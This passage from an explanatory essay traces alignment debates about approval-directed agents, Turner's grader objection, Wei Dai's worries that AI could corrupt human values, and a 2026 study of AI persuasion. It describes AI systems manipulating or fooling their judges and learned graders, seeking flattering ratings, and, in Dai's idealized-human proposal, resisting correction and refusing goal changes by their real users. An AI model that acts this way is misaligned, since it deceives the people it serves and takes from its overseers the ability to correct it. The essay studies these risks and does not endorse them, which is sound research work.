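| Fix the roof | 8 | 8 |
| Persuade Hugh to rate everything 10 | 10 | 1 |

If Arthur counts the rating he will get afterwards, successful persuasion wins by 10 to 8. It might fail, though, and leave Hugh annoyed enough to give Arthur a 2. If it succeeds with probability p, its expected rating is

10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

which exceeds 8 only when p is above 0.75. A clumsy Arthur therefore fixes the roof and looks trustworthy. The same Arthur turns to persuasion once he gets good enough at it, with no change in what he is trying to do.

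If the present Hugh judges Arthur's plan to change him, he rates it a 1. Becoming more persuasive doesn't help Arthur, because the more likely the plan is to work, the more Hugh dislikes it.

Both versions of Arthur seek Hugh's approval, so wanting approval can't by itself explain the manipulation. The important difference is whether Arthur can affect the judgement he is trying to satisfy. On this view, approval-direction is a remedy for manipulation, as Christiano intended with his counterfactual ratings. Current chatbots are closer to the version that manipulates, because the people whose ratings train them have usually read the answer first, and it may already have influenced their judgement.

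The remedy depends on Hugh understanding the plan, which is the condition in the last column of the table. If Arthur describes the same plan as "put Hugh's mind at rest about the house", the present Hugh might give it a 9, and Arthur would choose it over the repair.

### A stand-in for Hugh, and plans he can't follow

No real person could judge all of an agent's plans. Byrnes points out that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, and he estimates that useful AI labour would require billions or trillions of such judgements. The agent therefore needs a learned stand-in for Hugh. Byrnes reports this problem as the first of two challenges from Demski, and asks what happens when the stand-in disagrees with the real Hugh.

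This matches Demski's post, in which he asks how anyone can trust the learned model of human evaluation. Elsewhere in the post, his example of teaching an AI to build bridges shows why the question is hard.

In the simplest method, people label sensor recordings as showing a successful bridge or not, and the AI learns to tell the two kinds apart. It can then meet the learned criterion by showing its own camera a video of bridge-building. People can add recordings of such tricks as negative examples, but they would have to think of every trick in advance.

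A better method has the AI first learn a model of the physical world, then learn which situations in that model count as building a bridge. A video no longer counts, because no bridge exists. But Demski noticed that another rule fits the examples at least as well as the intended one: a bridge is whatever the humans labelled as a bridge in this training set. More negative examples can't rule this out, because a counterexample would have to be labelled both as a bridge and as not a bridge.

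A stand-in for Hugh has the same problem. Suppose Hugh rates 1,000 plans and overrates 30 of them because he misses a flaw. A stand-in that predicts what he would think on reflection matches 970 of the recorded ratings, while one that reproduces his mistakes matches all 1,000, so ordinary training will favor the second.

Demski suggested asking people to classify made-up examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The intended rule and the faulty one then give different answers. But people would need an explanation of what the AI's model contained, a problem he called "its own pandora's box."

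Byrnes's second challenge is that the present human may not understand the plan. In his example, an AI is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase means nothing to the human supervisor, so a faithful imitation of the supervisor can't evaluate the idea either.

Byrnes's account differs from Demski's here. Demski's second problem was how an approval-directed agent could compete with systems that plan ahead. His agent asks for approval one action at a time, so it loses the advantage of comparing long sequences of actions. In Byrnes's version, the stand-in judges whole plans, so the agent can look ahead, but only as far as the stand-in can follow. Demski did worry about whether people could understand an AI's ideas, but he raised that concern in connection with the made-up examples.

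A commenter on Byrnes's post thought that rewarding the AI for explanations the simulated human understands might partly solve both problems. The commenter argued that the AI didn't start with the strange concept, so it must have built it from other concepts that may be easier to grasp. This might work for some ideas, but it also makes the AI search for explanations that a model of a human will accept, which Yudkowsky warned against.

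### Turner's objection to the judge inside the agent

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that moving the judge inside the agent doesn't solve the problem if the agent still aims for a high score from it. He considered designs in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" evaluates them. If the actor cares only about the grade, it will look for any plan that gets a high one, including plans that fool the grader. The grader can be hypothetical, with no real person or machine for the actor to tamper with. For example, the grade might be the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while.

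Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She can make him care about those things directly, or make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard-working and well-behaved. At first, he does his homework in either case.

The boy who cares about his mother's evaluations chooses plans by consulting a model of her in his head. As he gets cleverer, he learns more about how the model works. His mother has a crush on his gym teacher, so the model gives slightly higher scores to plans that involve spending time near the teacher, and he starts doing that instead of working. Eventually he finds that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees raises the model's score from 8 or 9 to ten million. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for ways to raise the model's score.

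Turner quoted Demski on observation-utility agents and said his own point went further. The boy already evaluates possible futures with the judge in his head, as Demski's remedy recommends, and he learns to fool that judge. In the roof example, the present Hugh still rejects a plan to persuade him to rate everything 10, but Arthur will keep searching until he finds another plan that his model of the present Hugh overrates.

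Turner thought this would happen even with simple goals, such as planting flowers or petting dogs, if a superintelligent actor searched a large enough range of real-world plans. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of comparable intelligence. He applied his criticism to approval-directed agents that could choose among many expressive actions, such as writing three paragraphs of English. He thought the problem would be fairly mild if the set of possible actions was small.

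He was criticizing an agent that wants high grades, and he said explicitly that he wasn't objecting to the use of grades in training. Training on approval might produce an agent that cares about the work itself, and his argument doesn't settle whether it does.

### The best reply to Turner

Another alignment researcher accepted that an agent which optimizes for evaluations will exploit their errors, but asked what the alternative was. Any useful AI must be very selective about its plans, and information about which plans are good must somehow come from people. A mother may fail to give her son exactly the values she intended. He might instead come to value difficult work for its own sake, and take harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Likewise, an AI that people meant to teach about diamonds might learn to value pictures of diamonds if they once rewarded it for a picture by mistake.

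In the first case the agent fools a judge who has the right aims, and in the second it competently pursues the wrong aims. The researcher saw no general reason to think the second risk was smaller. A grader also only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors. Its judgments can also change, and if people haven't decided whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, it can favour plans that help them decide.

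Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect either. A person can love their mother without loving her in exactly the right way, and an agent that cares about diamonds tries to avoid fooling itself about them. The researcher replied that slightly wrong values are still dangerous, because they direct everything the agent does. They never agreed on a definition that covered approval-directed agents but excluded the agent Turner preferred, and Turner acknowledged that he was still somewhat confused about the distinction.

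The reply answers the claim that designers should abandon graders, because Turner hadn't shown that his alternative was safer overall. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that using present Hugh as the judge removes the incentive to manipulate. Such a judge removes the agent's incentive to change the real Hugh, but an agent that maximizes the stand-in's rating still has an incentive to look for plans that would mislead the stand-in.

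### Byrnes on pride in honesty

Byrnes doesn't expect Christiano's amplification scheme to work, but he thinks approval-direction may be viable without it, because people sometimes seem to behave this way. He imagines Alex, who is proud of being honest and greatly admires an honest man, also called Hugh. This Hugh is a role model and has no power over what Alex does.

Alex would love Hugh's praise. He is confident he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest, and the trick would impress the future Hugh. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he finds the plan unpleasant and drops it. The imagined Hugh judges the plan as the present Hugh would, which protects the real Hugh from manipulation.

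Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, his name for a hypothetical part of the brain's innate reward system that produces a small burst of pleasure when people think of themselves as someone their idol would admire. He suggests that an AI built on similar principles to the brain might have something comparable, with its human supervisor as the idol. If so, approval-direction would at least be compatible with powerful general intelligence.

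Byrnes asks whether the example solves either of the problems he takes from Demski, or offers a path to safe AI, and answers, "I don't know!" In a footnote he allows that Alex may go through with the deception anyway, because other considerations can outweigh the imagined disapproval. The example also depends on what Alex believes Hugh values, which may not be what Hugh really values.

One commenter pressed him on both problems, arguing that nothing corrects an imagined judge that drifts away from what is good. The commenter also suggested that many of the cleverest people go into mathematics because others can check their work there, and avoid fields such as philosophy where others can't. Humans would then have the same difficulty as approval-directed AI, so their example couldn't show that it can be solved. People who behave well may also do so partly because their intelligence is limited,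 and designers can't rely on that limit in an AI.

Byrnes replied that he had no plan for making AI safe and wasn't proposing to copy human pride into machines. He said that if even a few people sometimes act on a self-image when they are sure nobody will find out, then brains can do this, and he wanted to know how. He compared himself to the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but built an aeroplane that didn't look like a bird.

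Another commenter offered a less flattering explanation, that Alex avoids deceiving Hugh because Hugh would turn against him if he found out. Alex would then be honest because of how he expects the future Hugh to react. Byrnes's cases of people who expect never to be caught count against this, though he describes them in general terms and cites no study.

The example also has little bearing on Turner's objection, because Alex isn't trying to get the highest possible rating from the Hugh he imagines. He considers a plan or two, and one of them makes him feel ashamed. People who want a particular answer from their conscience can often get it. Turner gives the example of someone who wants a golden laptop and dwells on how buying it would stimulate the economy and so help people. Alex could similarly tell himself that the truth would only upset Hugh. An AI that compared millions of plans for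 their effect on its imagined supervisor would have far more chances to find an excuse that worked.

Hibbard expected that an AI rewarded for how highly people in the future rate that future would alter those people, by surgery if necessary, to get better ratings. He was writing about AI with a better model of the world than any human has. He gave no date for the behaviour, though he quoted Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 2029 for human-level AI. Demski expected agents to manipulate whatever definition of human preference they were given, because the definition refers to people they can influence. He spoke of "highly capable systems" but set no threshold or date, and didn't say what form the manipulation would take. Neither said whether weaker systems would manipulate people.

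## Wei Dai, 2018, on manipulation by an AI that is trying to help

Hibbard and Demski looked for designs that would remove an AI's incentive to change the people who judge it. Wei Dai, who had spent some time looking for problems in Christiano's approach, argued that an AI without that incentive could still change people by accident while trying to help them. He made this argument in two short posts from December 2018, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* and *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, both in the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* collection.

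### Where human judgement stops working

Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of two problems that affect machine-learning systems. One is adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary to a person but make a trained system fail badly. For instance, tiny changes to the pixels in a photograph of a cat can make an image classifier label it a dog. The other is distributional shift, where inputs differ from the training data and classifiers become unreliable.

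Christiano asked what the comparison added to the fact that people behave badly in some situations. Dai replied that it had changed his view of how many such situations there are. He had thought of human failures as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases, but now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly all around it.

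One of Dai's examples is a computer game in which a species of apparently sentient creatures has evolved by accident. It is unclear whether the player may shut the game down, and whether it matters if the player saves it first but never plans to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy. Dai doubted that gut feeling could settle this, because instincts developed in a narrow range of circumstances. Always leaving the game running isn't safe either, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

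A commenter trusted instinct more than reflection, arguing that instinct is what makes people object when someone's grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai came to think that instinct and explicit reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults had already got past this check through human persuasion alone.

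Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong when there is nothing to compare them with except those same values. Dai answered that people's value judgements may be close to random in unfamiliar situations, and that it didn't seem right to treat random answers as anyone's real values. The commenter expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations instead of ranking them at random. Dai then revised his account to say that values apply to a person's mental picture of a situation, so a person can't evaluate a situation that is too alien to picture. He added that the process that forms the picture can also go wrong, and suggested that many ineffective charities succeed by fooling the part of the brain that estimates how much good a donation will do.

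The revised version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on any theory of people's true values. For example, a donor who wanted to save lives but paid for glossy brochures has made a mistake by his own standards.

### How a helpful AI could find the weak points

Dai named several ways an AI could do this kind of damage unintentionally. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or put them in situations so new that their values no longer applied. It could offer options that are irresistible to some part of human motivation, like stronger versions of today's addictive video games and social media. It could in effect search for adversarial examples by trying to find out what people most want or like. And it could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are "wrong but extremely persuasive", perhaps because someone asked for help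 thinking through a question.

Suppose Hugh asks an AI to help him work out what he owes to people who will live centuries from now. The AI's goal is for him to reach a view he will endorse, so it tests arguments on a model of him and shows him one that it predicts he will accept. Hugh accepts 90% of sound arguments and only 1% of unsound ones. If half of the arguments he meets in ordinary life are sound, about 99% of those he accepts are sound, so the AI has good reason to treat his agreement as evidence of truth.

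But the AI can generate millions of strange arguments, and perhaps only 1 in 1,000 is sound. In that case, only about 8% of the arguments Hugh accepts are sound, even though he is as careful as before. His error rate would probably rise too, because the subject is unfamiliar.

After accepting a bad argument, Hugh rewrites his will and tells the AI to serve his new values, which it faithfully does. If it asks whether he regrets the change, he says no. The outcome resembles that of the argument that would "mindhack" Hugh in the 2014 LessWrong exchange, but the agent there stood to gain a higher rating, while this AI was only trying to find out what Hugh believes on reflection.

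Dai acknowledged that new technologies would create new addictions even without AI, but he expected AI to make matters worse by speeding up technology more than people's understanding of how to handle it. In *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, he added that he thought several approaches to alignment would mainly accelerate progress on problems that resemble the easier levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which classifies computational problems by difficulty. The lowest levels include problems whose solutions are quick to check. It is fairly easy to check whether a new battery works, but nobody has a comparable test for a moral theory. If philosophy is among the harder problems, people could get powerful new technologies long before they had the wisdom to use them.

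### Manipulation on behalf of other people

The second problem Dai considered neglected is deliberate manipulation. He expected a world with many AIs, some serving other owners and some serving nobody. Owners would have a strong incentive to use their AIs to change other people's values, even if the victims lost more than the owners gained.

He thought the attackers would have an advantage. An attacking AI can learn by trial and error, because it can easily measure its success by checking whether the target now holds the intended view or has started doing what the AI's owner wants. A defending AI has no such measure, because nobody knows how to draw the line between manipulation and useful discussion. Hugh could protect himself by cutting off all outside contact, including contact with other people who might be passing on an AI's messages, but he would also lose most of what helps him think.

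People with simple, settled values would be easier to protect from manipulation. Someone who only wants to glorify his god can tell his AI to block any message that might change his mind. Dai couldn't do that, because he was unsure of his own values and wanted to keep learning.

Dai also worried on the Effective Altruism Forum about anyone with an agenda using persuasion technology, and quoted Christiano's prediction of a world where it is "dicey for your browser to uncritically display sentences written by an untrusted party."

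In deliberate manipulation of this kind, the AI serves someone other than the person it manipulates. Making every AI loyal to its own user therefore wouldn't prevent it, but good relations between the owners might. One researcher saw it as an example of the general danger from competing AIs, like an arms race, and thought it more important to avoid such competition.

### Whether a careful AI could avoid the damage

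A commenter responded to the unintended problem by arguing that if Dai thinks it is wrong to corrupt people's values, an AI that shares his values will think so too. The commenter added that a superintelligent AI would be much smarter than Dai, so it would presumably think of the danger and try hard to avoid it.

Dai answered that other people may not have thought of the problem, or may not care much about it, and under some alignment schemes their AIs would care no more than they do. Even his own AI could get stuck, because it might need to know more about his values to make some choices and not know how to ask him without risking changing them. If it were very cautious, it would be paralysed or settle for many second-rate decisions, but if it were less cautious, it might corrupt him despite trying not to. A similar difficulty about training came up in a LessWrong discussion of Christiano's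 amplification scheme. Long exchanges may corrupt the person the AI is talking to, but short ones leave out information that the AI needs.

Another commenter argued that the problem must be either unsolvable or harmless. It is unsolvable if people can never identify the cases in which their values go wrong. If they can, then their complete values are sound, and an AI that models those values accurately will be just as immune to the problem.

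This leaves out the most likely case, in which people can identify some of the failures, but only slowly or with help. Hugh might believe a bad argument tonight and see the flaw in a month, or his sister might see it at once. An AI could allow for this by showing him the best case on each side, encouraging him to talk to other people, and refusing to help with anything irreversible until he had taken time to reconsider. It could do this without being able to tell which arguments are sound. These precautions would fail against a bad argument that everyone keeps believing, so Dai's worry still applies to those arguments.

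One researcher, who found the analogy weaker than it looked, argued that people can reason explicitly and often know the limits of their knowledge, so they should be able to notice when something strange is going on. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training examples. Dai agreed that enough time and discussion with friendly people might eventually lead to correct judgements, but perhaps only for the few especially good at reasoning. He didn't expect the safeguard to hold against something that searched much harder for its weak points than a human persuader can.

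### Idealized humans and the two jobs of a real one

Dai proposed giving the final say to idealized humans, computer emulations of human brains living together in a safe, familiar virtual environment where nobody could manipulate them. The AI's ultimate goal would be whatever they concluded after reflection. No computer could run this emulation in practice, so the AI would start by learning from real people, whose views would be the best available evidence of what the idealized humans would say. If the real people became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them.

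This would make the AI resist its own users. Dai said the AI should protect itself from real humans from the start, in case they had become corrupt in a way it couldn't detect, and should refuse any attempt to change its ultimate goal. Elsewhere in the discussion he wrote that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, is in some ways opposed to safety. Christiano thought this showed only that real humans may be the wrong people for an AI to take correction from, and that designers might prefer an idealized version. But if the designers specified the idealized humans badly, nobody outside could fix the mistake. This danger was one of the reasons Christiano dropped explicit goals in 2014.

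A researcher objected that he trusted real people more than idealized ones who had to judge from a distance. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding acceptable until he let someone do it to him. Dai replied that the idealized humans could also choose to have such experiences, but only once they felt ready. The researcher withdrew the objection.

Christiano accepted much of Dai's argument. He agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He described their disagreement as mild and mostly about how important and tractable each problem was. He was glad for others to work on the problem Dai raised, but thought he was better placed to work on getting AI systems to try to do what their users want.

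Christiano also distinguished two roles that people have in amplification. In the first, they train the AI to reason helpfully, and designers can select and train these people, check their work and arrange the process to tolerate their remaining faults. In the second, they are the users whom the finished AI helps to get what they really want, and designers can't replace them with more careful people. To help users, he suggested research into what distorts people's values, AI systems that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and changes to institutions and default settings. He expected AI systems to do most of the thinking about this in the long run, but granted that a lot of damage could happen first.

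Under this division, approval-direction might give Hugh an AI that wants to help him, but it can't ensure that he will still want sensible things after a few years of its help.

### Objections that nobody wrote down

Dai was surprised by how little people had discussed his comparison with adversarial examples. He wrote that his earlier attempts to raise it with researchers had mostly met with silence, and asked why. One researcher explained that writing in public takes a lot of time, and that people who agree with a post usually say nothing. He therefore took silence as weak evidence of agreement.

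In 2017, in the comments on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dai wrote that various people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently examined Christiano's approach but "have not written down their criticisms". He estimated that the approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Christiano replied that his approach was also much more concrete, which made it easier to criticize. Another participant had some objections but expected the approach to be useful even if they were right. Dai asked whether those objections were written down anywhere.

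He worried that each reader had found a different objection and decided that it wasn't so bad. If ten readers each find a separate flaw with a 10% chance of being fatal, each of them gives the approach a 90% chance of surviving. But if the flaws are independent, the approach has only about a 35% chance of surviving all ten.

Any reconstruction of this debate is incomplete because it relies on the critiques that somebody had the time and inclination to post, which may not be the strongest or the most widely held. Even Christiano's changes of mind were easy to miss. While rereading one of Christiano's posts from March 2016, Dai found a bracketed note added later and inferred from it that Christiano had come to consider other parts of his approach harder than informed oversight.

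### How persuasive AI systems have become

Early AI systems could not match the rhetoric of the professional debaters they competed against, but newer ones are more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were leading models of 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

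| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

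The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The lead of 4.1 comes from a separate estimate for each experiment, which put the AI's lead before coaching at 6.0. No individual persuader in the first two experiments scored above the AI average.

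The AI's advantage seems to come from volume rather than any deep insight into psychology. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims closely tracked how far people changed their minds.

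Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which is the result most relevant to Dai's argument. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and deploys the AI. An AI therefore doesn't need to be superintelligent to make wrong but persuasive arguments, at least when people have 15 minutes and no chance to check them.

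In the fourth experiment, an AI and 18 professional fundraisers tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. If Hugh put off a decision for ten months, only about a seventh of the AI's original effect would remain, which is some comfort. But he might talk to his AI every day, and nobody has yet tested whether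 repeated conversations make the effect last.

The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a change of opinion on a policy is much smaller than a change in values.

The study provides little evidence about systems trained only for approval. The researchers told the models to persuade people and measured how far people moved towards a position chosen in advance, not how highly they rated the AI. They didn't compare models before and after training on human ratings, so the results show what such models can do on request, not what approval training makes them inclined to do. An approval-trained model may not need to change anyone's mind, because it can agree with the user, as the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 tended to do. The study also didn't test Dai's helpful AI, which persuades people of something false without being asked.

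In 2018, Dai expected that AI systems sincerely trying to help people would accidentally corrupt their values by giving them sudden power, irresistible options or persuasive but bad arguments, because an AI that looks for what people want relies on human judgement even where that judgement no longer works. He also expected AIs that serve other people to corrupt values deliberately. He set no capability threshold and gave no date. His examples suggest an AI that can develop new technology faster than people learn to live with it, or argue better than they can check. However, he thought manipulation would be relatively easy for an AI to learn. He left open how common such failures would be and whether an AI could learn to recognize them in time.
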